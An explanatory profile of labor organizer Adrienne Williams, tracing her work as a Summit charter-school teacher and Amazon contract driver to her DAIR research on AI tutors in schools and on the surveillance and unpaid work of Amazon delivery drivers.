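# Adrienne Williams, from teacher and Amazon driver to researcher at the Distributed AI Research Institute

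## What did Adrienne Williams do before AI research?

Adrienne Williams is a labor organizer from Richmond, California, and a research fellow at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded in 2021. Researchers in this field usually come from computing or the social sciences, but Williams has a degree in graphic design and previously taught at a charter school and drove a delivery van for Amazon. Software determined much of her daily work in both jobs. When the public radio station KQED invited her and Gebru to discuss an essay they had co-written, it introduced Williams as "a former Amazon delivery driver and organizer." Information about her earlier years comes mostly from interviews and one speech, so much of it is her own account.

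### Teaching at Summit

Williams could not make a living as a graphic designer in California, she told Mary Jirmanus Saba in *Housework of the Movement*, an undated interview in the magazine Convergence. She turned to substitute teaching for Sling Education, which sends substitutes to private schools and charter schools (publicly funded but privately managed). In Oakland she saw children who could not write and charter schools that offered no English classes. After six months she took a full-time job teaching seventh and eighth grade in Richmond for Summit Public Schools, a West Coast charter network. She has not said what year she started, but she was already organizing there in 2018, according to *Adrienne Williams*, her staff profile at DAIR.

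Summit's selling point was personalized learning, which the math teacher Michael Pershan defines in Education Week (2026) as "the use of technology to individualize instruction for students." At Summit, students sat at computers, worked through a "playlist" of material at their own pace, and moved on after getting eight of ten questions right in an online quiz. They did this for 16 hours a week, according to a description by the journalist Matt Barnum reproduced by the Network for Public Education.

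The argument for the method is that in an ordinary classroom, everyone hears the same explanation at the same speed, whether or not it suits them. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, hoped that letting each child set the pace would transform results. According to Education Next's *Ed-Tech Utopia Is Over*, Stanford's CREDO, a research center that studies charter schools, found that Summit's schools had positive effects on achievement, though smaller ones than networks such as KIPP that rely on teacher-led lessons. Summit also gave its pupils long-term mentors and project work, so nobody can attribute these results to the software alone. In an essay for the think tank FREOPP, the founder of Kairos Academies, a charter network that used Summit's platform, acknowledges the platform's drawbacks but still defends personalized learning as a way to close the achievement gap.

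Williams told Saba that her pupils spent five or six hours a day online and then had two hours of online homework every night. She said they had neck pain, back pain and migraines, and their eyesight was getting worse. Nobody expected them to finish work on time, and children who were failing often got A's. In *Billionaires, Influencers, and Ed Tech*, a podcast with Bender and Hanna (2024), she recalled pupils cheerfully explaining how they cheated the platform. She also recalled parents who had moved their children elsewhere and then had to pay tutors to bring them up to the level of the local district. She did not consider the teaching personal either. "My kids did the exact same projects and the exact same lessons," she told Honor Rush in *The hidden agenda of edtech*, an undated interview. She argues that only a teacher who knows the child can personalize anything.

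Williams's figure for screen time, which comes to 25 or 30 hours a week, is high but not implausible. Barnum's figure is 16 hours a week, or more than three hours a day, but it covers only the self-paced sessions, and pupils may have done other schoolwork on the same laptops. Williams recalls that when other schools complained, Zuckerberg told them no child should be online for more than 90 minutes a day, a limit that both figures exceed. The Prindle Institute's *Summit Learning and Experiments in Education* recounts that students in several public schools protested against the software, and that parents and students in McPherson, Kansas, objected to the screen time. Williams's claims about grading are harder to check. In a 2020 speech she accused Summit of falsifying grades, graduation rates and college acceptance rates. Her fullest example, that administrators paid for students to apply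 to a university that accepts everyone, came from a teacher at another Summit school. CREDO's results are hard to reconcile with the claim that children across the network learned nothing, though an average for the network could hide poor results at one school.

Williams has called Summit "co-created" by Zuckerberg, and DAIR's profile describes it as a "tech owned" charter school. Both phrases overstate a real connection. Facebook helped build the software Summit's students used, and Zuckerberg's fortune paid for much of it, but neither he nor Facebook owned the schools. Diane Tavenner founded Summit, according to the editors' notes to Rush's interview. Facebook staff worked on the software, the Summit Learning platform, from 2014 to 2017, and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI) then took over the work. Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, set up CZI to donate and invest their Facebook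 shares, and according to Mother Jones they pledged hundreds of millions of dollars a year to personalized learning. Summit gave the platform away to schools around the country with support from Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and the Bezos Family Foundation, and Education Next counted 72,000 students on it. A nonprofit now runs the platform under the name Gradient Learning, and Chan chairs its board.

Summit's teachers also served as mentors, and they were told to meet each child weekly and type up the conversations on their work computers. Twelve-year-olds told Williams about eating disorders, sexual abuse and parents facing deportation. She refused to enter the notes, which she believed went straight to engineers at Facebook's parent company, now Meta. According to the editors of Rush's interview, there is no public evidence that Meta's engineers see such data, and by the editors' dates Facebook's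 staff had left the project before 2018. But CZI had access to everything that students, teachers and parents entered. Its promise never to share student information with Facebook covers only data that identifies a child. Once names were removed, Gradient's terms allowed use "for any lawful purpose," as the National Education Policy Center found when it read the contracts. As far as anyone can show, the notes did not go to Meta's engineers, but Williams is right that they did not stay between teacher and child.

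Williams organized at the school by talking first to unhappy parents and then to the children. She says many parents withdrew their daughters because the school had no protocol for sexual assault. She quit in 2019, and by her count six other Black teachers left at the same time. She took her complaints to reporters and to the ACLU and the NAACP. Both organizations told her she had a case but declined to help.

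Summit's teachers were forming a union, Unite Summit, in those same months. It began in January 2019, and on June 7, the last day of the school year, the network dismissed three of the union's leaders, according to an appeal that the education historian Diane Ravitch published on her blog. No source lists Williams as a member, and she has said that her first exposure to labor organizing came in 2020, which suggests that she was not one.

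### Driving for an Amazon contractor

Williams took the driving job in 2019, hoping it would clear her head. She worked for a Delivery Service Partner (DSP), one of the contractors that hire the drivers of Amazon-branded vans. "We don't work for Amazon, even though I wear an Amazon uniform," she told the news agency AFP in May 2020. Amazon had about 800 such contractors worldwide at the time, and had offered its own employees $10,000 to quit and start one. In Amazon's own feature on a day in the life of a driver, the driver arrives at an Amazon delivery station and greets the contractor's owner as the boss. But Amazon's app sets the route and the order of the stops. One interviewee told ABC 17 News that a court would have to decide whether the contractors are really separate businesses.

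For Williams, the arrangement meant in practice that nobody was clearly responsible. Her contractor had promised health benefits but did not provide them. She said Amazon expected contractors to pay for benefits and most could not afford to, so she did not put this down to malice. In March 2020, her daughter's school closed and she stopped work. Amazon's staff first told her that its relief fund for workers in difficulty did not cover her and later that it did, but by May she had received nothing.

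Drivers also had to use Mentor, a phone app from eDriving that measures braking, acceleration, cornering, speeding and distraction, gives each driver a daily score, and assigns short coaching modules. Contractors qualified for certain bonuses only if their drivers averaged above 800 on a scale from 100 to 850, according to Vice's *Amazon Drivers Are Instructed to Drive Recklessly to Meet Delivery Quotas*, and could lose their routes after a run of low scores. Drivers told Vice that their companies had them drive carefully for a few hours to get a good score, then switch the app off and hurry.

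Amazon introduced AI cameras in its vans after Williams had left, so they are part of her later research on drivers, not her own experience of the job. In February 2021 Business Insider (2021) reported that Amazon was fitting all its delivery vehicles with Driveri, a Netradyne camera system that films continuously and speaks a warning when it detects a violation. Four lenses cover the road, the driver and the sides of the van, and the system flags 16 kinds of violation, according to Royle (2023), in *Amazon driver breaks down the A.I. system watching workers for safety violations*. One driver complained that a sip of coffee at the wheel counted as distraction. Amazon responded that collisions had fallen 35% since it began using the cameras.

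In a summer 2020 interview with Liberation News, Williams said her delivery van had reached 122 degrees Fahrenheit (50°C) inside with the air conditioning on, because the stops were too close together for it to cool. One day she left work in an ambulance. Drivers got one warm 12-ounce bottle of water for shifts of eight to twelve hours, and when she asked a manager for information on heat illness, there was none. Her trainers had told her that drivers would be fired for fighting back against an attacker or carrying pepper spray. Customers left notes asking for packages to be left in the backyard, where she did not want to go alone at night. She also said that drivers were not paid for all their work, and her later research tried to calculate how much they were owed. Drivers could also lose their jobs over too much overtime or an upset customer.

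Saba (2020) filmed Williams for The Intercept, mostly in May and June, and put her claims to Amazon. The company replied that "nothing is more important than the safety of our employees and partners." It also said it required the Mentor app only on the delivery devices it provided, not on workers' personal phones. This is consistent with the app maker's guide, which tells drivers to install it on "your delivery device." Neither reply addressed the temperature in the van. Williams's account of it has general support from a later letter by a bipartisan group of senators, who complained that DSP drivers had worked in extreme heat without air conditioning (Vote Smart, *Baldwin Joins Bipartisan Group of Senators in Calling Out Amazon's Mistreatment*). The senators cited an estimate of 18.3 injuries per 100 drivers in 2021, up 38% from the year before, which would put the rate at about 13 per 100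 in 2020, when Williams was driving.

### Organizing the warehouses

Before the pandemic, Williams had been asking other drivers what a fair wage would be. When COVID-19 hit, she stayed home with her daughter for three months without pay. She has called this Amazon's worst mistake with her, because it gave her time to stew. She met people from the Gig Workers Collective and the union UNITE HERE, as well as Chris Smalls, whom Amazon had fired after he organized a walkout at its Staten Island warehouse. On May 1, 2020, about two weeks after she began organizing, workers walked out at Amazon and several other companies, and she stood outside Amazon's Richmond warehouse with a sign saying that a person who works full time should be able to pay rent.

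Through these contacts, Williams co-founded Bay Area Amazonians, a group of warehouse workers and drivers. She was introducing herself as a founding member by June 19, when the dockworkers' union, the ILWU, shut down the Port of Oakland for Juneteenth, the day that commemorates the end of slavery in the United States. In her speech there, which the journal Spectre printed as *Passing the Whip to Bezos* (2020), she publicly connected her experiences at the school and as a driver for the first time. She argued that Zuckerberg and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, keep people in line through poverty, poor education and fear, and that they give to charity what they ought to pay in wages and taxes. The speech is imprecise in places: Williams said, for instance, that Bezos makes massive donations to charter networks like Summit, but Education Next names the donor as the Bezos Family Foundation, which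 his parents set up.

She nearly did not get to speak. She told Saba later that the organizers had used her picture in the publicity but invited only a man from her own group, who had not done the local work. Her friends had to make a fuss to get her a slot. The opening of her speech supports her account, since she tells the crowd that nobody had reached out to her and asks people to make room.

The ILWU appealed to her as a model because longshoremen are well paid and do not quit. Amazon's workers, she said, turn over every six months to a year, so a core group of organizers has to keep re-forming. Drivers were also hard to organize because they entered the warehouse only twice a day, to collect packages and to sign out, and hardly met the people who worked inside. Williams believes that Bezos designed the company this way to keep unions out, but she offers no evidence of intent.

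The group's largest action took place on August 1, 2020, in San Leandro, south of Oakland. On July 2, Amazon had told workers at its DSF4 warehouse there that a colleague who was last on site on June 19 had tested positive for the coronavirus. More cases followed, and a petition to close the building for two weeks and pay everyone for that time, *Close DSF4 for deep cleaning and pay workers for the time off* (2020), got 1,000 signatures within a week. Williams quit driving in the last week of July, according to KTVU's *Amazon workers demand safer conditions at San Leandro warehouse*, and on August 1 a caravan of cars drove to the site to deliver the petition.

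Several dozen people took part, including workers from Tesla's nearby Fremont factory and members of local unions. Organizers told Vice that the cars kept Amazon's vans from leaving for about three hours (*Amazon Workers Blocked Delivery Trucks From Leaving a Warehouse for Hours*, 2020). John Hopkins, who worked at the warehouse and led the protest, handed over the petition. Managers would not talk to the organizers, according to *Workers and supporters shut down San Leandro Amazon Warehouse* in Liberation News, the newspaper of a party that helped run the caravan. Besides the cleaning, the group wanted daily van sterilization, starting pay of $30 an hour, full medical benefits and a route designer in every warehouse. Williams told Vice that employees in Seattle drew up the drivers' routes, which were dangerous and inefficient in ways that a conversation with the drivers would have fixed.

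Amazon responded that it had spent over $800 million on COVID-19 safety in the first half of the year and gave two weeks' pay to anyone quarantined after a diagnosis or exposure. Vice, however, reported that only workers with a confirmed or presumed case received the pay. There is no known later report that Amazon closed the San Leandro site for cleaning, so the protest seems to have achieved three hours of disruption and some discussion among workers. Hopkins said everyone on his shift was talking about it that night. State regulators also posed little threat to Amazon. In October, California's workplace safety agency fined the company for coronavirus violations at two other sites, and CalMatters (2020) reported that the fines were $935 each.

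This episode probably explains the claim in the Social Science Research Council's *Adrienne Williams*, a later fellowship profile, that she "worked to shut down Amazon warehouses." The demand on record was for a temporary closure with pay, and the blockade lasted a morning. The profile also credits her with protecting pregnant workers' rights and providing testimony for policymakers, but no other public record of her part in either has turned up. Amazon's treatment of pregnant workers was a real issue nearby. Vice's *Amazon Denied a Worker Pregnancy Accommodations. Then She Miscarried* described a packer in Tracy, an inland warehouse town that serves the Bay Area, who asked for lighter duty in 2020 and did not get it. Senators asked for a federal inquiry in September 2021, and in September 2026 four former warehouse employees filed a proposed nationwide class action over similar treatment,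 as Fortune (2026) reported.

### The school and the van

Williams has said that she "instantly" recognized the similarity between the van and the school. In her view, the delivery job was the school "in a different package" because the company watched its workers, broke safety rules and left part of their work unpaid. Convergence's profile *Adrienne Williams* also mentions a lack of openness about the technology. The similarity is clearest in the software. At Summit, a platform gave children their next task and stored what they did, and the teacher's private conversations were also meant to be entered into a computer. In the van, one app gave the driver the next stop and another scored the driver's braking. In both places, the people subject to the system had little say in it and could not easily learn where the records went. The comparison is weaker on pay, because Williams has given few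 details of unpaid work at the school.

After two rounds of organizing, Williams concluded that most of the people she approached agreed with her but were unable to act because they had a landlord to fight and a sick parent to look after, or no one to mind their children. She told Saba that a movement should therefore start by providing childcare, groceries, and money for those who lose their jobs, so that people can take risks. She also wanted workers to have protection from retaliation, in the form of a number to call when they feel unsafe and want someone to come and sit on the porch. She wanted them to learn why data and surveillance matter and how much the technology companies earn.

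After Amazon learned that Williams was organizing, she said, she could no longer sit in the break room because managers noticed whenever she was there, and anyone she spoke to might face retaliation. If that happened, she could offer them only some babysitting and perhaps a hundred dollars. "Without a safety net, people were reluctant to even talk to me," she said.

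## How did Williams come to DAIR, and what is the work there?

Williams quit driving in July 2020, and her first known work with DAIR was in October 2022. No announcement of her joining has turned up, nor any account of how she and Gebru met. It is easier to see why DAIR would want her, since Gebru had also fallen out with a technology company over her work and meant the institute to be a place for people who did not fit elsewhere.

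### An institute outside the industry

Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team until December 2020. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI researcher Timnit Gebru launches Distributed AI Research Institute* (2021), Google terminated her after managers asked her to retract a paper on the dangers of large language models, which are AI systems trained on huge amounts of text. Google said at the time that it had accepted her resignation. She launched DAIR on December 2, 2021. It started with $3.7 million from foundations, according to The Next Web's *Can Timnit Gebru's new lab challenge big tech's control over AI research?* (2021).

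DAIR's first funders were the Ford, MacArthur and Open Society foundations and the Kapor Center, according to the institute's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute On Anniversary of Ouster* (2021). The Rockefeller Foundation announced nearly $200,000 more in *Grants to Black in AI and DAIR to Advance Efforts* (2022). The MacArthur Foundation's page on *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* lists an $800,000 grant from 2025.

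This money makes DAIR independent of technology companies but not of foundations. On DAIR's second anniversary, Gebru said she expected the institute to someday take a stand that would anger someone powerful in the nonprofit world and put everyone's job at risk, so she wanted to find other sources of income.

DAIR's hiring follows from its view that research should start with the people a technology affects most. Gebru wants to avoid "parachute science," in which researchers drop into a community, take what they need and leave, so the staff stay in their own communities. In 2023 the team of 15 included refugee advocates and labor organizers (Rebernik, 2023). One research fellow, Raesetje Sefala, grew up in a South African township. She worked with others raised in townships to label satellite images by type of neighborhood, and they used the images to show that apartheid-era segregation persists.

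A former driver has a similar advantage in studying Amazon. She knows, for instance, that drivers the Mentor app marks down may have to do unpaid "homework," which an outsider looking at pay slips would miss. But an organizer who already believes that Amazon underpays its drivers may find it easiest to recruit drivers who agree. Williams's experience of the job helps her choose what to measure, but she can't infer from it how common a problem is, so her figures depend on her sample and her arithmetic.

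### Three fellowships

Williams wrote the October 2022 essay, *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence*, with Gebru and the researcher Milagros Miceli for the magazine Noema. By December 2022 DAIR was calling her a research fellow in its report on its first anniversary event, where she gave a ten-minute talk on wage theft from Amazon drivers. By August 2025 DAIR's staff page listed her as "Researcher," although the biography below still used research fellow. An author note in Visible Magazine describes her as a "research fellow and employee," so DAIR employs her and she is not just an affiliate.

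Williams has held two other fellowships while at DAIR. On June 21, 2023, the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), an American nonprofit that funds social research, named her one of seven new fellows in its Just Tech program. According to SSRC's *Introducing the 2023–2025 Just Tech Fellows* (2023), more than 300 people applied. Fellows get $100,000 a year for two years to spend as they see fit, and SSRC adds money for expenses and joint projects. The award gave Williams the kind of safety net she had wanted for the workers she organized. She proposed to interview drivers, run focus groups and build a calculator that would show drivers how much pay they were owed.

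The second, the Public Voices Fellowship on Technology in the Public Interest, teaches people who know a subject to write about it for the general public. The OpEd Project, which tries to widen the range of people who shape public debate, runs it with the MacArthur Foundation. Fellows attend four online meetings, work with a journalist as coach and commit to at least two opinion pieces, according to The OpEd Project's *Public Voices Fellowship on Technology in the Public Interest*. Williams was a fellow from September 2023 to May 2024. The MacArthur Foundation listed the 20 fellows on October 11, 2023, in *Public Voices Fellows to Shape Discourse on Technology in the Public Interest*. One undated article from Williams's time in the program is *What Senator Cory Booker gets wrong about Black people and AI*, a response to a conversation Booker had with technology insiders about equity and discrimination.

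Williams's research career depends heavily on a small group of funders that share an interest in the public effects of technology. Her three fellowship programs each chose their own fellows, but the MacArthur Foundation helps fund all three and the Ford Foundation helps fund two.

### Colleagues and public appearances

Gebru was still DAIR's executive director in August 2026, when Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026) interviewed her. She is a computer scientist who knows how companies build AI systems, and her exit from Google made her well known outside the field. Miceli is an ethnographer who studies data work, the human labor of producing, labeling and checking data for AI systems. Gebru and Alex Hanna told Communications of the ACM that Miceli has studied data annotators in Argentina and Bulgaria. Miceli then started the Data Workers' Inquiry, which invites data workers to name the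 companies that exploit them and, if they choose, to organize against them. She recalls that funders "nodded politely" until they understood what she was proposing, and that Gebru was the first to offer help.

Coulter reports in *Google has lost 2 ethical AI researchers to a research institute* that Hanna, DAIR's director of research, left Google's ethical AI team to join the institute. Hanna also hosts the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 with the linguist Emily Bender. Another fellow, Krystal Kauffman, is the lead organizer of Turkopticon, an advocacy group for data workers. Like Williams, she came to research through organizing.

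Williams has presented her work on radio, at a university and on Hanna's podcast. She and Gebru appeared on KQED's program Forum, in the episode *The Fight for "Ethical AI" and the Hidden Laborers Behind Artificial Intelligence*, to discuss the Noema essay, which argues that millions of underpaid workers keep AI systems running. KQED's page has no broadcast date or transcript, but it describes the essay as recent.

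At Yale, Williams presented *Driven Down*, her report on Amazon drivers, at a symposium of INDL, an international network of researchers on digital labor. The program gives the date as April 29 but omits the year, which was probably 2026. She also moderated the closing round table with Kauffman, Ligia Guallpa of the union Workers United, and Kriangsak Teerakowitkajorn, who directs a labor institute in Bangkok. There is no known record of what any of them said.

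### The case against AI tutors

Williams discussed AI in schools most fully in the podcast episode of November 18, 2024, in which she, Bender and Hanna criticized three promotional pieces. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative had announced grants to bring teachers and software developers together. Sal Khan, who founded the online-lesson site Khan Academy, had given a TED talk promising every student an AI tutor. Bill Gates had blogged about an elementary school in Newark that was trying out Khan's tutor, Khanmigo.

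Khan's argument begins with a 1984 study by the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom, who found that students with a one-to-one tutor scored two standard deviations higher than students in an ordinary class, enough to lift an average student to about the 98th percentile. Human tutors for everyone would cost too much, so Khan proposes software. Gates adds that children in poor schools would get something only richer families could buy until now.

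Hanna objected that the study is old, but a stronger objection is that later research found much smaller effects. Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan pooled 96 randomized trials of human tutoring in *The Impressive Effects of Tutoring on PreK-12 Learning* (2020) and found an average gain of 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 64th percentile. That is still a large effect for a school program, but it is much smaller than Bloom's.

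Williams rejected the premise because, in her experience, children seldom fall behind for lack of a good explanation. Most of her work as a teacher was asking how they were, what had happened yesterday and whether they had made up with a friend. Once they had eaten and nobody was bullying them, they learned quickly. She would spend the money on classroom aides and therapists, and thinks extra tutors would then be unnecessary. "The last thing that's going to help is some vacant AI bot," she said of a child with too much on their mind. She also bet a hundred dollars that nobody could make such software cheat-proof. In her own classes, she discussed the reading with everyone and had the few students who had not followed it see her at lunch.

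She also distrusted the promise that teachers would help shape the tools. She thought teachers would give up their expertise in staff meetings, as one more unpaid duty, and a company would sell it. She worried about privacy as well. Khan Academy says that parents and teachers can read a child's chats with Khanmigo, and that the system emails an adult when it detects something inappropriate. Williams said that alerts from some school software go straight to the police. She had heard of a boy who looked up his mother's cervical cancer, after which police and child protection officers came to his school. The story is secondhand and she did not say which product was involved, so it isn't evidence about Khanmigo, but it is a reason to ask Khan Academy where its alerts go.

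Her most interesting argument is about class. She said that Lakeside, the private school in Seattle that Gates's children attended, teaches students to build games and understand technology, whereas poor schools use technology to "deal with" children and collect their data. If AI tutors were as good as their backers claim, she argues, rich schools would be the first to want them. Khan has said that his own child uses the tutor, which Williams dismissed as "Lies" without giving evidence. Even if she is right about rich schools, this is weak evidence against the tutors, because a school that can afford human tutors has little reason to buy an artificial one, while a school that can't might still gain from it. The argument works better as a complaint about budgets, since money spent on software can't be spent on aides.

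Williams was careless about some of the history. She said that in 2009 the government let Gates experiment on 8% of American schools, "like millions of schools," but the country has only about 130,000. Her conclusion from his record is more reasonable. By her account, Gates spent about nine years promoting small schools before admitting they had not worked, and those schools had meanwhile lost the sports teams and clubs that kept some students going. She wants regulators to keep new tools out of classrooms until their benefits outweigh their harms.

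By that test, the trials of AI tutors so far are encouraging in places, but they also show that the tools can do harm. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani and colleagues tested two versions of a chatbot on nearly a thousand high school math students in Turkey. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than classmates without one, but 17% worse on the exam that followed, when they had to work alone. Many had asked the chatbot for the answers, much as Williams would have predicted. A second version, which gave teacher-written hints instead of answers, raised practice scores by 127% but had no significant effect on exam scores.

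Other trials found gains. At Harvard, Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared a carefully designed AI tutor with a well-taught physics class, and students learned more than twice as much from the tutor in less time. But these were undergraduates at a highly selective university, and few of them needed someone to check whether they had eaten. A World Bank trial in Nigeria by De Simone and colleagues (2025) studied a setting more like the schools Williams has in mind. Secondary students who used a chatbot in an after-school program for six weeks gained about 0.3 standard deviations. Teachers guided the sessions and the comparison group had no extra classes, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the chatbot from that of more time with a teacher.

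All three trials used models that are now well out of date. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which weakens Williams's complaint that the bots hallucinate, but they are also better at doing a student's homework.

### Technology that helps the teacher

On the podcast, Williams said that AI "should not be anywhere near education." She is much more favorable toward software in *A Future of Thriving Students and Teachers*, an undated essay for DAIR's Possible Futures series. The series invites short speculative pieces about the technology people could build if they stopped treating today's technology as inevitable. Williams imagines tools that handle scheduling and some of the grading, write plans for substitute teachers, and show within days which ideas a class has not understood. Teachers would spend the time saved with their students.

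Williams writes of "automated tools" in the essay and never mentions AI, but some of what she describes is hard to distinguish from what Khan and Gates are promoting. Software would suggest activities, generate materials to match each student's progress and tailor the homework. Summit used to promise much the same. Williams would change who is in charge. Her tools are meant to keep teachers in the profession, whereas she believes the industry wants to replace them. Each child would also own a digital portfolio from kindergarten through high school, which only the child and their guardians could open in full.

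Some evidence supports giving the software to the adult. In *Tutor CoPilot* (2024), Wang and colleagues reported a randomized trial with 900 human tutors and 1,800 students, in which an AI system suggested to some of the tutors what to say next. Those tutors' students were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was 9 points for students of the lowest-rated tutors. The improvement is modest, but it fits Williams's idea that software should support a person who knows the child.

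Her plan for the data is less convincing. She wants teachers to begin the year with a "comprehensive" profile of every student, with contributions from families and previous teachers, but she would also let them see only what they need for the current year. Such a profile could easily include the kind of confidences she refused to type up at Summit. School districts would analyze live data on students and local incomes and automatically send more money to schools with low test scores. In the essay, Williams does not explain how they could do this if the records stay with families. She also does not consider that schools might adjust their numbers to get the money, although she has accused Summit of falsifying its own.

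## What did the research on Amazon drivers find?

Williams's main research at DAIR is *Driven Down*, a report on Amazon's delivery drivers that DAIR released in October 2025. She was the lead author, with Alex Hanna and Sandra Barcenas. They argue that Amazon's apps and cameras make the drivers' work harder and more dangerous, leave part of it unpaid, and let Amazon control people it says it does not employ.

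The report draws on in-depth interviews and on Williams's own time as a driver, according to *How Amazon Is Laying Off Some Workers While Spying on Others* (Muldowney and Hanna, 2025). The researchers interviewed drivers from around the United States and changed their names to protect them from retaliation, according to Wilkins's *Amazon Tells Driver to Keep Delivering Packages Amid Raging Wildfire*. Neither account gives the number of drivers or explains how the researchers found them, so it is hard to tell how typical they were. Williams never drove with the Netradyne cameras, so the evidence on the cameras has to come from the people she interviewed.

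### A driver's day

Drivers start the day with a stand-up meeting at the contractor. Amazon gives contractors talking points for these meetings and tells them to leave time for its own presentations, according to company records that Eidelson obtained through freedom-of-information requests (*What Trump Delivered for Amazon*, 2026). Drivers then get an Android phone and use face recognition to log in to Amazon Flex, the app that sets their route (Rosenblum, *Amazon Workers Step Into Orwell’s “1984” Every Time They Enter Delivery Vans*, 2026).

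Before starting the van, drivers must also log in to Mentor, scan a code on the vehicle and fill in a report on its condition. If they skip the report, their manager gets a notification, and Amazon tracks who complies, according to eDriving's guide to the app.

Mentor scores the driving while the cameras film it. The former driver C. R. Calabria writes in Jacobin's *Amazon Is Perfecting Total Surveillance of Its Workforce* (2026) that Amazon's app sends the driver's location and pace to both Amazon and the contractor, and that when the camera detects an infraction, Amazon, the contractor and the driver all receive the video. Eidelson found that Amazon's systems also use yellow, orange and red to mark places where a driver has spent too long, and rank each contractor's drivers on a leaderboard.

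A driver with a poor record may have to do training on their own time, get fewer hours or lose the job. Amazon can also "deactivate" drivers, which bars them from delivering its packages. Contractors have a financial reason to discipline drivers. One of them, Johnathon Ervin, testified that Amazon would pay him less per package if it rated his company "fantastic" instead of "fantastic-plus."

Drivers found it much harder to get information to Amazon. Williams told Wilkins that her scanner displayed a question at the end of each shift about problems or dangers on the route. She always answered but never saw any response. Amazon later added a web form called Project Cheetah, and one driver said it could take months to fix a problem reported there. Williams thinks the form's real purpose is to identify workers who might want a union, but she had left before Amazon introduced it, and the drivers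 complained only that it did not work.

A driver the report calls Johnny had a route near Big Bear Lake, California, that ran into a wildfire. He said Amazon acknowledged the danger and told him to deliver what he could. Ervin says he sent Amazon videos of closed roads during a 2023 winter storm, but a manager still ordered his drivers out. Amazon told Eidelson that it monitors the weather around the clock and can tell drivers to seek shelter.

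### The truck and the seatbelt

A driver called Pablo braked hard when a truck came toward him in his own lane, and the truck swerved out of the way and rolled over. Mentor recorded the braking, and his score fell from 850 to about 650. When his contractor sent him a scolding text, he told them to check the camera footage, which he says saved him. But his manager had no idea how to restore the score, and Pablo recalled saying, "So next time I'm just gonna crash to keep my score."

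Mentor measures how hard a driver brakes but cannot detect the reason. Contractors still have to care about the scores because bonuses are tied to their average. In a team of 20, Pablo's one stop would have lowered the average by 10 points. Another driver, Madeline, said she was expected to slam on the brakes when a light turned yellow, because the camera would penalize her for running a red light. Braking that hard could avoid the camera penalty but lower her Mentor score.

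Johnny lost his job over seatbelt alerts. He said the sensors had failed across his contractor's vans and that the contractor had told Amazon, but the system recorded seven violations while he was wearing his belt. He learned of his dismissal a few days later by phone call and voicemail.

Both stories come only from the drivers, and Amazon has not given its side of either. But drivers have complained of false alarms for years. In a 2021 Motherboard article that the AI Incident Database reproduces, one driver said the camera shouted at him whenever another car cut him off. A driver told Fortune (2023) that a colleague got a violation for using his phone after scratching his beard. More recently, drivers told Eidelson that the cameras had flagged them for yawning, or because their breasts hid the seatbelt.

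This is good evidence that the systems make mistakes, but it does not show how often. Amazon says drivers and contractors can dispute anything they think is inaccurate, and the driver with the itchy beard did. Amazon could settle much of the argument by publishing how many alerts are issued, disputed and withdrawn.

### How much unpaid work?

Williams claims that drivers lose small amounts of pay every day to wage theft, meaning employers' failure to pay wages they owe. A slide on DAIR's web page *Worker surveillance and wage theft* puts the loss at $2,500 to $2,600 for stand-up meetings and $1,875 to $7,800 for Mentor. It also lists the AI cameras, without a figure.

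The slide leaves out the period, the minutes and the hourly wage, but the totals fit a year of full-time work. Someone who works five days a week works 250 days in 50 weeks and 260 days in 52. At $10 a day, that comes to exactly $2,500 and $2,600, and a driver earning $20 an hour would lose $10 through a half-hour unpaid meeting:

0.5 hours × $20 × 250 days = $2,500

The Mentor range works out the same way, with a low end of $7.50 a day for 250 days and a high end of $30 a day for 260. At $20 an hour, that is 22 to 90 minutes of unpaid work a day. DAIR may have used other assumptions, but any that produce these totals at drivers' usual wages must involve a lot of time. Together, the two estimates equal 11% to 25% of a year's pay.

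The figure for meetings is plausible for a driver whose contractor starts counting paid hours after the meeting. The top figure for Mentor is much harder to believe as a typical loss. eDriving's *Your Personal Driving Coach* describes the app's coaching modules as short, and it is hard to reach an hour and a half a day even with the login and the vehicle check. The yearly totals also assume that drivers work five days a week for a full year, but many leave within months, and a driver working four days a week would lose about $2,080 a year to the meetings.

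But the slide leaves out some losses. Axios' *Delivery drivers sue Amazon for wage theft* (2022) reported that drivers who sued Amazon and its contractors in Washington State in 2022 said they had to miss rest breaks, and that state law entitled them to ten minutes' extra pay for each missed break. At $20 an hour, one missed break a day would add up to about $830 a year in extra pay. Drivers can lose more when they are locked out of the system. Deion Steppes, who drove for Ervin, testified that Amazon took him off the road because he had not watched a five-minute training video. He struggled for days to log in and watch it, then went weeks without pay while he waited for Amazon to reactivate him.

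The calculator Williams planned under her Just Tech fellowship would be more useful than a single estimate for all drivers, because so much depends on the contractor and the driver. No published version has been found, although the fellowship was due to end in 2025.

Such a tool is feasible. *FareShare* (2025) describes one that helps labor organizers estimate what drivers lost when a platform such as Uber or Lyft cut them off. Staff at a drivers' organization tried it for three months from December 2024 and kept using it afterward. That tool can import a driver's trips and earnings from the platforms, but a calculator for Amazon drivers would have to count minutes missing from payroll records. It would need either the drivers' own notes or the login times that Amazon and eDriving hold.

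### Does the surveillance make driving safer?

Muldowney and Hanna write that the apps make both drivers and the public less safe, because drivers rush and skip breaks to keep up. Amazon says the technology protects them. The company is not known to have replied publicly to *Driven Down*, but it answered many of the same complaints when Eidelson raised them in 2026. It said that only a few trained staff review camera footage, and only after a safety event, and that drivers can turn the cameras off during breaks. It also said that there are no fixed quotas, that routes include several breaks, and that drivers finish the vast majority of routes on time or early. But finishing early doesn't show that drivers took their breaks, because those who skip breaks also finish early.

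There is a reasonable case for the cameras. A defense of Amazon in the trade magazine Automotive Fleet argues that even responsible drivers get distracted and miss things, so a company with a large fleet should not rely on good intentions. The fall in collisions that Amazon reports would be impressive if it held up, but the figure is the company's own and does not compare vans with and without cameras. The senators cited a rise in injuries in 2021, while Amazon was installing the cameras, but this doesn't disprove the reported fall in collisions, since drivers also get hurt lifting boxes and running from dogs. The cameras may well prevent some crashes while the pace of the work causes other injuries.

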